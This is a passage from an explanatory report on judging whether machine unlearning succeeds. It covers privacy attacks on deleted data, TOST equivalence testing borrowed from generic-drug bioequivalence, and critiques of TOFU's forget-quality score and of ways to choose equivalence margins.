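| MNIST, small neural network | 0.496 | 0.511 |

An attacker who has the model from both before and after a deletion can learn more than one who has only the original. With a decision tree, the ordinary attack on the original model could not tell who was in the training data, but after the deletion, an attack using both versions could do so very well. The person who asked for deletion therefore ended up with less privacy than if they had not asked. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that decision trees are especially vulnerable because removing one example can change the structure of the tree.

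The danger varies a great deal, however, and on MNIST the attack barely beat guessing. The models in these experiments had only 5,000 training examples each, so a single deletion probably mattered more than it would in a model trained on millions. But the attack still worked when the developer deleted several examples together or added new data at the same time.

Later attacks recover more than membership. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) describes how an attacker who can query both the original and the unlearned model can infer a deleted example's label, and how one who has both sets of parameters can recover some of its features. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack on language models that extracts deleted text after exact retraining when the attacker can see both models' word probabilities. Open-weight models are the obvious case, because a developer who releases a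 retrained version can't recall downloaded copies of the old one.

Improving the unlearning step cannot fix this, because the unlearned model in these attacks is already a retrained one. A defence has to change what the developer publishes or how the original model is trained. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that hiding all but the highest probability did not stop their attack. Publishing only the predicted label stopped it, as did temperature scaling, which adjusts how confident the published probabilities are. Differential privacy worked as well, but a developer has to build it into the original training.

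## Equivalence tests and what a large p-value cannot show

Retraining gives a different model each time, so an unlearned model will always differ somewhat from a retrained one. The evaluator has to decide whether the data show that the difference is small enough. Drug regulators have faced the same problem with generic medicines for decades, and much of their method carries over to unlearning.

### Showing that a generic drug matches the original

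A company that wants to sell a generic drug usually shows that its product delivers the same ingredient into the blood as the original, at about the same rate and to about the same extent. This is called bioequivalence, and the company doesn't usually repeat the large trials that showed the original works. For ordinary tablets and capsules, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) follows a guideline written by the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns drug rules across countries. FDA published it as *M13A Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024).

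The recommended study is a randomised crossover trial. At least 12 people, normally healthy volunteers, take a single dose of each product in random order, with enough time between doses for the first to leave the body. Researchers take repeated blood samples and calculate the peak concentration (Cmax) and the area under the concentration curve (AUC), which measures total exposure. Since every volunteer takes both products, differences between people largely cancel out.

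The analysis uses logarithms because it compares the two drugs' averages as a ratio. The acceptable range for the generic's average is 80% to 125% of the original's. The logarithms of these limits are −0.223 and +0.223, which are equally far from zero, the value for identical averages.

Suppose the average difference in log AUC across 24 volunteers is −0.05, with a standard error of 0.04. This means the generic delivers about 95% as much of the drug as the original. The 90% confidence interval is −0.05 ± 1.717 × 0.04, which converts back to a ratio between 89% and 102%. The whole interval lies between 80% and 125%, so the generic passes on AUC, though it must also pass on Cmax. A generic with an estimated ratio of 82% would probably fail, because its interval would almost certainly extend below 80%.

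The FDA has recommended this approach since at least 1992, according to its 2001 *Guidance for Industry*. The 2026 replacement, *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence*, also covers special cases such as highly variable drugs. These guidances are recommendations, so a company can use another method that satisfies the law.

### Why the null hypothesis is reversed

An ordinary significance test starts from the null hypothesis that there is no difference. Its p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if that hypothesis is true. A small p-value is evidence of a difference, but a large one may mean either that there is no difference or that the study was too small or too noisy to find it.

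The wording of American law makes it easy to confuse finding no significant difference with showing equivalence. According to the FDA's *Bioequivalence Studies With Pharmacokinetic Endpoints for Drugs Submitted Under an ANDA* (2026), a generic drug is bioequivalent under the statute if its rate and extent of absorption "do not show a significant difference" from the original's. If regulators applied an ordinary significance test, a company could help its product pass by testing very few people and measuring the drug levels in their blood imprecisely.

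Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, starts from the opposite assumption. Let μ_T and μ_R be the true averages of the test and reference products, and let θ be the equivalence margin, the largest difference that experts have decided in advance doesn't matter. The hypotheses are:

H₀: μ_T − μ_R ≤ −θ or μ_T − μ_R ≥ θ

H₁: −θ < μ_T − μ_R < θ

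The products count as different until the data rule out a difference as large as the margin. If the data don't rule this out, the study has shown neither equivalence nor a difference. Schuirmann points out that a later study of the same products might still show equivalence.

The reversal changes which error the 5% limit applies to. With the ordinary null hypothesis, it limits the chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist, which would hurt the manufacturer, but not the chance of missing a real difference, which would hurt patients. With the reversed hypothesis, it protects patients by limiting the chance of accepting an inadequate product. The manufacturer then bears the risk that a good product will fail, but can reduce this risk by paying for a larger trial.

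In unlearning, the person who asked for deletion is like the patient, and the developer is like the manufacturer. Reversing the null hypothesis protects that person, who can't run the experiment, and gives the developer a reason to run it well.

Before this approach took over, researchers often used a compromise that Schuirmann calls the power approach. They tested for a difference in the ordinary way and accepted a negative result if they estimated that the study would have had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the margin. This leads to absurd results, because better evidence that the difference is well inside the margin can turn a pass into a failure. In Schuirmann's example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. The products pass if the standard error is 6 but fail if it is 2, because the difference is then statistically significant.

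### Two one-sided tests

Schuirmann's procedure, usually called TOST, splits the reversed null hypothesis in two. One test asks whether the data rule out a true difference of −θ or lower, and the other whether they rule out θ or higher. If *d* is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the test statistics are

*t*₁ = (*d* + θ)/SE and *t*₂ = (θ − *d*)/SE

Both *t*₁ and *t*₂ must reach the one-sided 5% critical value, which is about 1.81 with 10 degrees of freedom (a measure of how much data went into estimating the standard error). In the example above, TOST reverses both results of the power approach. A standard error of 2 gives *t*₁ = 15 and *t*₂ = 5, so the study shows equivalence. A standard error of 6 gives *t*₁ = 5 and *t*₂ = 1.67, which is below 1.81, so the study does not show equivalence.

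A simpler way to carry out the same procedure is to calculate the ordinary 90% confidence interval for the difference and declare equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −θ and θ. With a standard error of 2, the interval is 6.4 to 13.6, which is inside ±20. With a standard error of 6, it is −0.9 to 20.9, which extends just past the upper limit.

The interval is 90% rather than 95% because there is one test at each end, and each allows a 5% chance of error. The overall chance of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true difference can't be both too low and too high.

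### TOFU's forget quality

TOFU compares an unlearned model with its reference model by applying an ordinary statistical test for a difference to their truth ratios. Maini and colleagues calculate the truth ratio for each question in the forget set by dividing the average probability of several wrong answers by the probability of a paraphrased right answer.

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test then compares the two models' ratios. Its statistic, *D*, is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of the unlearned model's ratios are below 0.5 but only 45% of the reference model's are, *D* is at least 0.15. When each model answers *n* questions, the formula that Maini and colleagues give for the p-value becomes

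p = 2e^(−*nD*²)

They call this p-value forget quality and treat larger values as better.

Their approach has two advantages. It uses the whole distribution of answers, whereas a t-test would compare only the averages. It also needs just one reference model, while the NeurIPS competition needed hundreds.

The p-value depends on *n* as well as *D*. If *D* is 0.15, forget quality is about 0.81 with 40 questions, 0.02 with 200 and 0.0002 with 400. A developer could therefore turn a clear failure into an apparent success by using 40 questions instead of 400.

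TOFU's checks show the same effect. The three standard forget sets contain 1%, 5% and 10% of the authors. Maini and colleagues compared each set's reference model with the original model, which had trained on every author, and with the base model, which had trained on none. The values of *D* below come from working backwards through the formula.

| Questions in the forget set | Original model, forget quality | Original model, *D* | Base model, forget quality | Base model, *D* |
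|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0.165 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.41 | 0.030 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.33 | 0.003 | 0.13 |

As the forget set grows, both models get closer to the reference as measured by *D* but score worse on forget quality. The sets also differ in their questions and reference models, but only the change in sample size can make the two measures move in opposite directions.

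The base model never saw the forgotten authors, yet it scores below the usual threshold of 0.05 on two of the three sets. Maini and colleagues nevertheless describe it as indistinguishable from the reference models. It probably differs from them because those models learned the style of TOFU's answers from the remaining authors. The test detects this difference with 400 questions but not with 40.

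Forget quality still ranks methods correctly by *D* when all are tested on the same questions, because a higher p-value then always means a smaller *D*. But it can't establish that any of them matches the reference. A score of 0.9 is not stronger evidence of a match than 0.3, because when two independent samples come from the same distribution, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

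Maini and colleagues also warn that a model that produces gibberish may get a high forget quality, because it may give right and wrong answers similarly low probabilities. They therefore report forget quality alongside a measure of general usefulness. This helps identify broken models, but a small sample can still produce a high forget quality.

A better score would still compare whole distributions but reverse the null hypothesis. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops such tests, which check whether the data rule out a distance between two distributions larger than a chosen margin. In its simulations with small samples, tests that relied on a bell-curve approximation controlled false declarations of equivalence poorly, while those based on resampling the data remained reliable. A forget set of 40 questions would make such a test harder to pass.

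### The same gap with five seeds and with twenty

Suppose a developer wants to show that an unlearned image classifier matches a retrained one, and sets the margin at ±3 percentage points of accuracy on the forget set. For each random seed, the developer trains an original model, unlearns the forget set from it, and trains another model from scratch on the retain set. The developer then subtracts the retrained model's accuracy from the unlearned model's to get one paired difference per seed. The differences average 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

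| | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Standard error | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| p-value for a difference | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.4 to 3.4 | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| Equivalent within ±3 points? | Not shown | Shown |

With five seeds, the ordinary test finds no significant difference. But the interval extends to 3.4 points, so the data are compatible with a gap larger than the margin. A developer who treats a large p-value as success would announce that the models match when the data don't establish that.

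With 20 seeds, the ordinary test finds a clear difference, so the same developer would now conclude that unlearning had failed. But the average gap hasn't changed, and the data rule out a gap as large as 3 points. The unlearned model really is slightly more accurate on the forget set than a retrained one, but by less than the amount the developer had declared unimportant.

A result can therefore be both "significantly different" and "equivalent", and with five seeds the tests establish neither. The equivalence conclusion depends on the 3-point margin, which needs its own justification.

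Comparing error bars by eye cannot replace an equivalence test. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) caution in *Bounding Retraining Equivalence and the Deletion Floor in Materials Machine Unlearning* that overlapping confidence intervals establish neither equivalence to retraining nor the absence of a difference.

Machine-learning studies often use very few seeds, which can make an equivalence test almost pointless. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) compares two methods using two seeds and a margin of ±0.01. The observed difference was only 0.0056, but the 90% interval ran from −0.032 to 0.043, nearly four times as wide as the range it had to fit inside. In simulations, a study with two seeds had only a few per cent chance of showing equivalence, whatever the true difference. A bootstrap interval, calculated by resampling the results,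 was much narrower, but the paper treats it as illustrative because it had only two seeds to resample.

The number of test questions matters as well as the number of seeds. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies TOST to the accuracy of language models before and after compression. When both models answer the same questions, the sample size depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If this share is *p*_d and the margin is *m*, the paper's formula for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is

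*n* = *p*_d × [(1.645 + 0.842)/*m*]²

For a margin of 2 points and models that disagree on 10% of questions, this gives about 1,550 questions. The formula is optimistic because it assumes a true difference of zero but allows for chance error in only one direction, when error in either direction can make the study fail. With 1,550 questions, the chance of success is about 60%, and raising it to 80% takes about 2,140. TOFU's largest forget set has 400 questions, which would be enough for a 2-point margin only if the two models disagreed on fewer than 2% of them.

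### Equivalence tests in unlearning research

In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) write that nobody appears to have used TOST for equivalence claims in unlearning before, and that researchers usually judge similarity by inspection. They used it to compare versions of SalUn, an unlearning method.

SalUn trains the model on the images to be forgotten, with random wrong labels, but changes only the parameters that seem most relevant to those images. To test whether this selection, called a mask, makes any difference, Habbati and colleagues compared SalUn's mask with a random mask of the same size and with no mask. They ran each version on ten classes, forgetting one class at a time, with three seeds per class. Averaging over the seeds left ten paired differences for each comparison. They set the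 equivalence margin at ±5 percentage points in advance.

One of their measures was prototype recovery. They averaged a model's internal representations of five pictures from the forgotten class, then counted how many other pictures of that class had representations closer to this average than to the averages for the remaining classes.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% | 25.5% |
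| Random mask | 93.9% | 26.7% |
| No mask | 93.6% | 27.4% |
| Retrained | 41.5% | 25.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the three versions were equivalent to one another under TOST (p < 0.001), so the mask made no meaningful difference to how much of the forgotten class remained recoverable. But all three were about 52 points above the retrained model, so none of them matched retraining.

On CIFAR-100 the results varied much more between classes. The versions differed by less than 2 points, but TOST couldn't show equivalence, and the ordinary test found no difference either. Habbati and colleagues estimate they would have needed about 40 classes instead of 10.

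Habbati and colleagues compared SalUn with retrained models using only the ordinary difference test. On CIFAR-100 the average gap in prototype recovery was 0.0 points, which was not significant, but they warn against reporting this as a perfect match. If the gaps varied between classes by about 13 points, the figure they give for this measure, the 90% interval would extend about 7.5 points either side of zero, well beyond the 5-point margin. A linear probe did show a gap, recognising 92.5% of the forgotten class after SalUn compared with 87.4% after retraining.

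Scharrenberg and Sun (2026) had used TOST similarly a month earlier, in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models on Dutch literary works, then used NPO to make the models unlearn those works. They tested whether the unlearned models' stylistic similarity to the works was equivalent, within ±0.1, to that of the models before fine-tuning. The models before fine-tuning are the kind of earlier checkpoint that Yoon and colleagues suggest as a substitute for retraining. The tests didn't establish equivalence. Scharrenberg and Sun describe equivalence as "rejected", but TOST can't reject equivalence.

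As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a TOST comparison between unlearned models and models retrained without the forget set. TOST is well established in medicine and takes little extra calculation, so the main obstacles are probably the computation needed for retraining and the need to justify an equivalence margin.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Each volunteer in a drug trial adds independent information about how the products behave in the population. In unlearning, the closest equivalent to a volunteer is a seed. Four hundred answers from one unlearned model and one retrained model can show that those two models perform similarly on such questions, but not how much results vary between retraining runs. The FDA recognises a similar problem with medicines in its guideline, and advises looking at more than one batch of the original product when choosing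 which to use in the trial.

The standard drug test also compares only averages. Suppose retrained models always score 82% on the forget set, while half of the unlearned models score 70% and half score 94%. The averages are identical, and with enough seeds TOST would show equivalence, but anyone who saw a model's score could tell whether it had been retrained or unlearned. This is a realistic concern for methods such as SSD, whose results varied widely between original models in the experiments by Lanyon and colleagues. The test therefore has to compare the spread of results as well as the average.

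Unlearning also has more outcomes to compare than generic drug testing does. A generic drug usually has to pass on two, Cmax and AUC, which regulators name in advance. A language model can differ from a retrained one in accuracy, confidence, wording, vulnerability to membership inference and many other ways. Many of these differences are correlated.

If a model has to pass on every measure, the chance of a false pass doesn't rise above 5%, but equivalent models fail more often. Suppose an unlearned model is truly equivalent and has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 tests. Its chance of passing them all is 12% if the tests are independent (0.9²⁰) and 90% if the results are perfectly correlated. *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (2024) also finds that TOST becomes more conservative on noisy data as the number of outcomes grows, most of all when the outcomes are independent.

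The opposite problem arises if passing any one test is enough. A developer might unlearn a model with 20 settings and publish the version that passes. If every version were exactly at the margin and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would wrongly pass would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Under the ICH guideline, a trial may need a stricter significance level if it tests several versions of a generic and success with any one is enough. In the United States, applicants for generic approval must submit all their bioequivalence studies of the same formulation, including failed ones. Unlearning research has no such requirement, so readers rarely know how many settings or measures a developer tried.

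Finally, people who attack models search for the inputs on which an unlearned model differs most from a retrained one, whereas nobody searches for the blood sample on which two tablets differ most. Average equivalence doesn't limit the worst-case difference, so an unlearned model could match a retrained one on average across 1,000 questions and still reveal a deleted phone number when someone words a question in a particular way.

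The (ε, δ) definition covers every possible measurement at once. Polat and colleagues work out what it implies for a single deleted record. Suppose errors are on a scale from 0 to 1, a retrained model's average error on the record is 0.1, and the unlearning method has a guarantee with ε = log 2 and δ = 0. The unlearned model's average error on that record must then be between 0.05 and 0.20. But showing that the two models' errors match on one record, or on a thousand, doesn't establish the guarantee.

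When a method has no such guarantee, an auditor can search for the worst case directly, but some gaps will appear by chance. Even if two sets of models are identical, about 50 of 1,000 ordinary tests will show a difference at the 5% level, and the largest gap may look alarming. The auditor therefore has to find questions that reveal weaknesses in one group of unlearned and retrained models, then measure the gap on those questions in a fresh group of each.

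## How wide the equivalence margin should be

With a wide enough margin, almost any model will pass an equivalence test. The ±3-point margin in the example with five and twenty seeds was arbitrary, and a developer who had picked ±4 would have passed with only five seeds. Allowing no difference at all would avoid the choice but reject even models that have nothing to forget.

### A margin of zero

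In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 and picked ten images at random as the forget set. They then applied simplified versions of four unlearning methods: SSD, random labels, fine-tuning and pruning. Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set, and pruning removes the neurons that respond most strongly to the forget set.

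The reference is the classifier retrained without the ten images, using the original settings of ten passes over the data in batches of 128. Two other models were also retrained without the images, one with five passes and one with batches of 256. Nothing in these models can come from the ten images, so they should pass any sensible standard.

Ribero and colleagues produced 5,000 models of each kind and split them into ten groups of 500. They ran several two-sample tests on each group, with the null hypothesis that the tested models and the reference models come from the same distribution. The table shows how often each test rejected that hypothesis.

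| Models compared with the reference | MMD, DrMMD and hockey-stick tests, no tolerance | KALE test, no tolerance | Hockey-stick test, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pruning | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| SSD | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Random labels | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Retrained, five passes | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
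| Retrained, batches of 256 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With no tolerance, three of the four tests rejected both kinds of retrained model every time. The fourth, KALE, rejected less often, but Ribero and colleagues attribute this to poor performance on the task, so its rejection rates of zero are not evidence of a match.

Google's account of the work, *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026), calls such rejections false positives. The tests were right to reject, because a different batch size does produce a different distribution of models. The rejections are false positives only when read as evidence that the model retains something of the forgotten images.

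Copying the original training settings exactly would solve the problem for retrained models but not for approximate methods. Their results always differ a little from those of retraining, so with a margin of zero the verdict depends mostly on how many models the auditor trains.

### A distance with a tolerance built in

The last column of the table comes from a test with some tolerance. It uses the hockey-stick divergence,

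HS(P, Q) = max over *S* of [P(*S*) − e^ε × Q(*S*)]

where P(*S*) is the probability that an unlearned model gives a result in the set *S*, and Q(*S*) is the same probability for a retrained model. The divergence counts only the part of P(*S*) that exceeds e^ε times Q(*S*). If it is zero in both directions, the two distributions meet the definition of approximate unlearning with that ε and a δ of zero.

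Suppose 50% of retrained models have low confidence in a forgotten photograph, 30% medium and 20% high, compared with 45%, 30% and 25% of unlearned models. When ε is 0, the divergence is the 5-point excess of unlearned models in the high group. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so the excess shrinks to 25 − 1.105 × 20 = 2.9 points. Once ε reaches log 1.25, or about 0.22, the divergence is zero in both directions.

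At ε = 0.1, the test rejected pruning and SSD once in ten attempts and never rejected random labels. It rejected retraining with five passes every time and retraining with larger batches four times, though with only ten attempts the true rate for larger batches could be between about 12% and 74%. By this measure, the three approximate methods are closer to the reference than a model that never saw the images but trained for half as long. This is probably because halving the training changes a classifier more than removing ten images does.

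The low numbers don't prove that pruning, SSD and random labels are within the tolerance. The null hypothesis here is that the difference is small enough, so a test with low power will pass almost any method. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* calls this setup robust testing and warns that it cannot show that there is no difference.

Such a test can be weak. Ribero and colleagues ran the hockey-stick test on SVT3, a faulty algorithm for answering database queries that doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. The test detected the violation in 9.5% of trials with 500 samples and 17.5% with 5,000.

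The test also sets its rejection threshold by shuffling the two groups of models together, which imitates two identical distributions. This keeps the false alarm rate to 5% when the distributions are identical, but doesn't guarantee that rate when they differ by slightly less than the tolerance. An auditor who wants to show that a difference is within ε = 0.1 would need a test that starts by assuming the difference is larger than 0.1, and a reason for choosing 0.1.

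### Margins set by convention

Researchers often choose a round number for the margin. Scharrenberg and Sun, for example, allowed ±0.1 for stylistic similarity, which is about half a category on their rating scale. That is easy to picture, but someone would still have to argue that half a category makes no difference to a copyright claim.

The MUSE benchmark accepts a privacy leakage of ±5% of the retrained model's AUC. For its news articles, where that AUC is 0.47, the unlearned model can have an AUC from about 0.45 to 0.49. If the retrained model's AUC were 0.8, the same rule would allow 0.76 to 0.84, a band almost twice as wide, even though the harm to anyone would be no different. Yu and colleagues ask only for "some ε > 0", which is enough for their theorem, but an audit needs a specific number.

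A shared convention stops developers from choosing a margin after seeing their results. Drug regulators use a standard range of 80% to 125% and depart from it for stated reasons. The European Medicines Agency tightens the range for total exposure to 90.00–111.11% for drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, meaning that a small change in dose can be dangerous or make the drug ineffective. It decides which drugs these are case by case, on clinical grounds. An unlearning standard could similarly have a default margin and a tighter one for medical records.

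### Margins based on retraining variability

Retrained models differ from one another, so it seems unreasonable to require an unlearned model to be closer to them than they are to each other. Habbati and colleagues used this reasoning to justify a margin of ±5 percentage points when comparing versions of SalUn. On CIFAR-10, their recovery measure had a standard deviation of about 3 to 4 points across seeds, and they argue that a difference within the margin cannot be distinguished from noise between runs.

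With a single run of each version, a difference smaller than the spread between seeds is hard to distinguish from noise. Averaging over many runs shrinks the noise, so an experiment can detect differences much smaller than that spread. Habbati and colleagues say that the margin is smaller than any difference that would matter to an attacker, but the spread between seeds cannot support this claim because it doesn't measure harm.

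*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* proposes another way to base the margin on the data, which is to choose the smallest margin that gives the test a set probability, such as 80%, of declaring equivalence when the two distributions are identical. If paired differences between unlearned and retrained models have a standard deviation of 2 points, a t-test version of this rule gives a margin of about 1.4 points with 20 seeds and 0.7 points with 80. The calculation helps with planning because it shows how small a difference a given budget can resolve. But using it as the standard for passing gives smaller experiments wider margins, which is the fault that equivalence testing was meant to correct.

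#### What regulators do with highly variable drugs

Some drugs produce very different blood levels when the same person takes the same tablet twice. Showing equivalence within the standard limits would then take a very large trial, so regulators let the limits widen with the variability of the original product. Schuirmann (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Narrow Therapeutic Index and Highly Variable Drug Products*, explains the American rule. If σ is the standard deviation of the original drug's log concentrations within one person, the permitted difference between the two products' log averages is

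|μ_T − μ_R| < log(1.25) × σ/0.25

or about 0.89σ. The FDA applies this only when the estimated σ is at least 0.294, a coefficient of variation (standard deviation as a percentage of the average) of about 30%. The EMA uses 0.76σ, applies it only to peak concentration, and stops widening the limits once the coefficient of variation reaches 50%. These are the resulting limits for the ratio of generic to original:

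| Variation within a person | EMA limits | Limits implied by the FDA formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80.0–125.0% | 80.0–125.0% |
| 40% | 74.6–134.0% | 70.9–141.0% |
| 50% | 69.8–143.2% | 65.6–152.4% |
| 80% | 69.8–143.2% | 53.4–187.3% |

Both agencies also require the estimated ratio itself to lie between 80% and 125%. *On the leveling-off properties of the new bioequivalence limits* (2011) describes the European version as a guard against accepting two products that differ significantly. The EMA also requires a clinical justification for the wider limits, a request for them before the trial, and evidence that the high variability isn't due to a few outliers. The two systems may converge, since the ICH is drafting a common guideline on highly variable drugs. The FDA expects the guideline to reach its next stage in June 2027.

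The wider limits have a medical rationale. The original drug proved safe and effective in clinical trials even though patients' blood levels varied widely from one dose to the next. Patients must therefore tolerate a wide range of levels, and a generic that produces a somewhat different average level should do no harm.

#### Would noisy training earn a laxer standard?

If unlearning used the generic-drug formula without further conditions, a model developer could obtain a wider margin by choosing training settings that give erratic results. A generic manufacturer cannot make the original drug more variable, but a model developer runs both the unlearning and the retraining. Unlearning also has no counterpart to the original drug's clinical trials. Nobody has shown that the people in the forget set are safe across the whole range of models that retraining might produce.

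Noise does offer one kind of protection, because it makes a deletion harder to detect. Suppose unlearned models are on average 1 point more accurate on the forget set than retrained ones, and accuracy follows a bell curve with the same spread for both. An observer who sees one model's accuracy, using a cutoff that wrongly flags 1% of retrained models, would catch about 37% of unlearned models if the standard deviation is 0.5 points, but only 1.7% if it is 5 points. Differential privacy deliberately adds noise on the same principle.

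The protection weakens if the observer can average over several models, and it doesn't extend to other harms. If unlearned models reveal a patient's diagnosis 5 percentage points more often than retrained models do, variation in the retrained models' rate doesn't protect the patient.

A margin scaled to variability is therefore reasonable when the aim is to hide a deletion, provided the developer fixes the training procedure in advance and the margin has a cap. The margin should also depend only on the spread among retrained models. Schuirmann makes the same point about drugs, where variability in the generic must not widen the limits it is tested against. In the seed experiments described earlier, SSD's forget accuracy had a standard deviation of about 21 points across original models, while retrained classifiers in another study varied by 0.45 points. Multiplying these figures by 0.89,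 as in the FDA formula, gives a margin of 19 points from SSD's spread and 0.4 points from that of the retrained classifiers.

For drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, the FDA also limits variability directly. The trial has to show that the generic's within-person standard deviation is less than 2.5 times the original's. A similar rule for unlearning would catch a method whose results match retraining on average but are far more scattered.

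### Margins based on harm

The best reason for a margin is that a difference of that size would not hurt anyone. When the harm is that an observer discovers the deletion, the (ε, δ) definition gives a direct way to calculate it. Let the true-positive rate (TPR) be the share of unlearned models that the observer correctly flags as unlearned, and the false-positive rate (FPR) the share of retrained models that the observer flags by mistake. The definition applies to any set of models, including the set that the observer flags, so

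TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

The table shows the consequences when δ is zero. The last two columns give the highest probability an observer could justifiably assign to the claim that a model they have flagged was unlearned, for two starting beliefs.

| ε | Highest TPR at a 1% FPR | Belief after a flag, starting from 1% | Belief after a flag, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 52% |
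| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20% | 17% | 95% |

At ε = 0.1 the observer learns almost nothing, but at ε = 3 an observer who started with even odds can become nearly certain. That would be unacceptable for the hospital whose patients all have the same disease. A developer can also choose ε by setting a limit on detection. If an observer with a 1% false-positive rate should detect at most 2% of unlearned models, ε can be no larger than log 2 (about 0.69).

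The value of δ needs the same care. With ε at 0.1, a δ of 0.01 raises the highest true-positive rate from 1.1% to 2.1%. This δ would also permit a method that works perfectly 99% of the time and leaves the model unchanged the other 1%. A company that used such a method for 10,000 separate requests could leave the model unchanged for about 100 of them.

Exposure also adds up across models. If a company separately unlearns the same record from ten models, each with ε = 0.3, the combined limit on what an observer of all ten can learn about the record rises to ε = 3.

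Polat and colleagues convert ε into prediction error instead. Suppose errors range from 0 to B, retrained models have an average error of Φ on the deleted record, and someone wants the unlearned model's average error to be at least τ, which is larger. With δ at zero, this is possible only if

ε ≥ max{log(τ/Φ), log[(B − Φ)/(B − τ)]}

Raising the error from 0.1 to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, requires an ε of at least log 5, or about 1.6. A developer who promises a smaller ε cannot also promise an error that high on the deleted record. Over-forgetting to this degree therefore requires a weaker guarantee, since ε = log 5 allows an observer with a 1% false-positive rate to identify as many as 5% of unlearned models.

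A strict harm-based margin is hard to check by experiment because the test requires so many models. Suppose an auditor chooses in advance a confidence level that 1% of retrained models exceed, and wants to show that the share of unlearned models exceeding it is within a factor of e^ε of the retrained share, in either direction. If the two kinds of model are identical, the auditor needs about 170,000 models of each kind for an 80% chance of success at ε = 0.1, and about 1,700 at ε = 1. These numbers cover only one measurement at one threshold. For small values of ε, a developer realistically needs a mathematical guarantee for the unlearning method.

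### Would the original model pass?

The margin should be narrower than the gap between the original model and a retrained one. Otherwise a developer could leave the model unchanged and pass the test. If the original classifier scores 84% on the forget set and retrained ones score 82%, a margin of ±3 points accepts the original model.

The gap can be very small when the forget set is a tiny part of the data. Polat and colleagues give a bound for models whose training objective has a single, well-defined minimum. Deleting one of *n* training examples changes a prediction by at most

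2GL/(μ*n*)

where G limits how strongly one example can pull on the parameters, L is how strongly predictions respond to the parameters, and μ is how sharply the objective curves upwards around its minimum. If these three stay the same, a dataset 100 times as large reduces the bound by a factor of 100. Neural networks don't satisfy the assumptions, but the bound shows why a fixed margin may be demanding for a small dataset and meaningless for a large one.

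Polat and colleagues therefore recommend always testing the unedited model as a control. Ribero and colleagues' results at ε = 0.1 lack this control, so we can't tell from them whether pruning and SSD did well or the unedited model would have passed too.

The developer has to measure the gap directly, because how well retrained models perform isn't a safe guide to it. Polat and colleagues compared two ways of fitting a model to data on crystal structures. The one with the lower typical error after deletion also had the larger change in prediction on more than half of the deleted records.

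Sometimes the original model differs less from a retrained model than valid retrained models differ from one another. A margin wide enough to accept every valid retrained model would then also accept the original. No margin can fix this, so the auditor needs a measurement that is more sensitive to the forget set and less sensitive to training details such as batch size.

### Nearer to the retrained model or the original?

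Ribero and colleagues avoid setting a margin by using the original model as a second point of comparison. Their relative test takes samples of original, unlearned and retrained models, and checks which of the other two groups the unlearned models resemble more. The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar models are within each group with how similar they are across groups:

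MMD² = average similarity within group 1 + average similarity within group 2 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

If the two groups have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. The null hypothesis is

MMD(unlearned, retrained) ≤ MMD(unlearned, original)

and rejecting it means that the unlearned models are closer to the original than to retraining. The test divides the difference between the two squared distances by its estimated standard error and compares the result with a bell curve.

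In ten repetitions, the relative test never rejected either kind of retrained model, so it fixed the problem that the two-sample tests had with them. It rejected fine-tuning, pruning and SSD every time, and it never rejected random labels. Ribero and colleagues stress that they used simplified versions of the methods, so the results don't show that SSD fails in general. But the choice of standard greatly changed the results for pruning and SSD, which had passed the test at ε = 0.1 nine times out of ten.

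The relative test is good for detecting a method that has done very little, but poor for establishing that unlearning succeeded. As in an ordinary significance test, a method passes unless the data show that unlearning failed, so with a small enough sample even the original model would usually pass. The low rejection rate for retrained models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier trained for half as long may be about equally far from both references, and the test would then rarely reject it either.

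A model can also pass when it has moved only slightly more than halfway from the original model's accuracy to that of retrained models. If the original scores 100% on the forget set and retrained models score 82%, the midpoint is 91%. A method that lowers accuracy to 90% is closer to retraining than to the original, even though 8 points of the 18-point gap remain.

An even bigger problem is that the test doesn't catch over-forgetting. On MUSE's questions about news articles, gradient ascent left the model further from the retrained model than it had been before any unlearning. It would still pass easily on this score alone, because it is 33.1 points from the retrained model and 63.9 from the original. A relative comparison passes any model that overshoots the retrained model's score, no matter how far.

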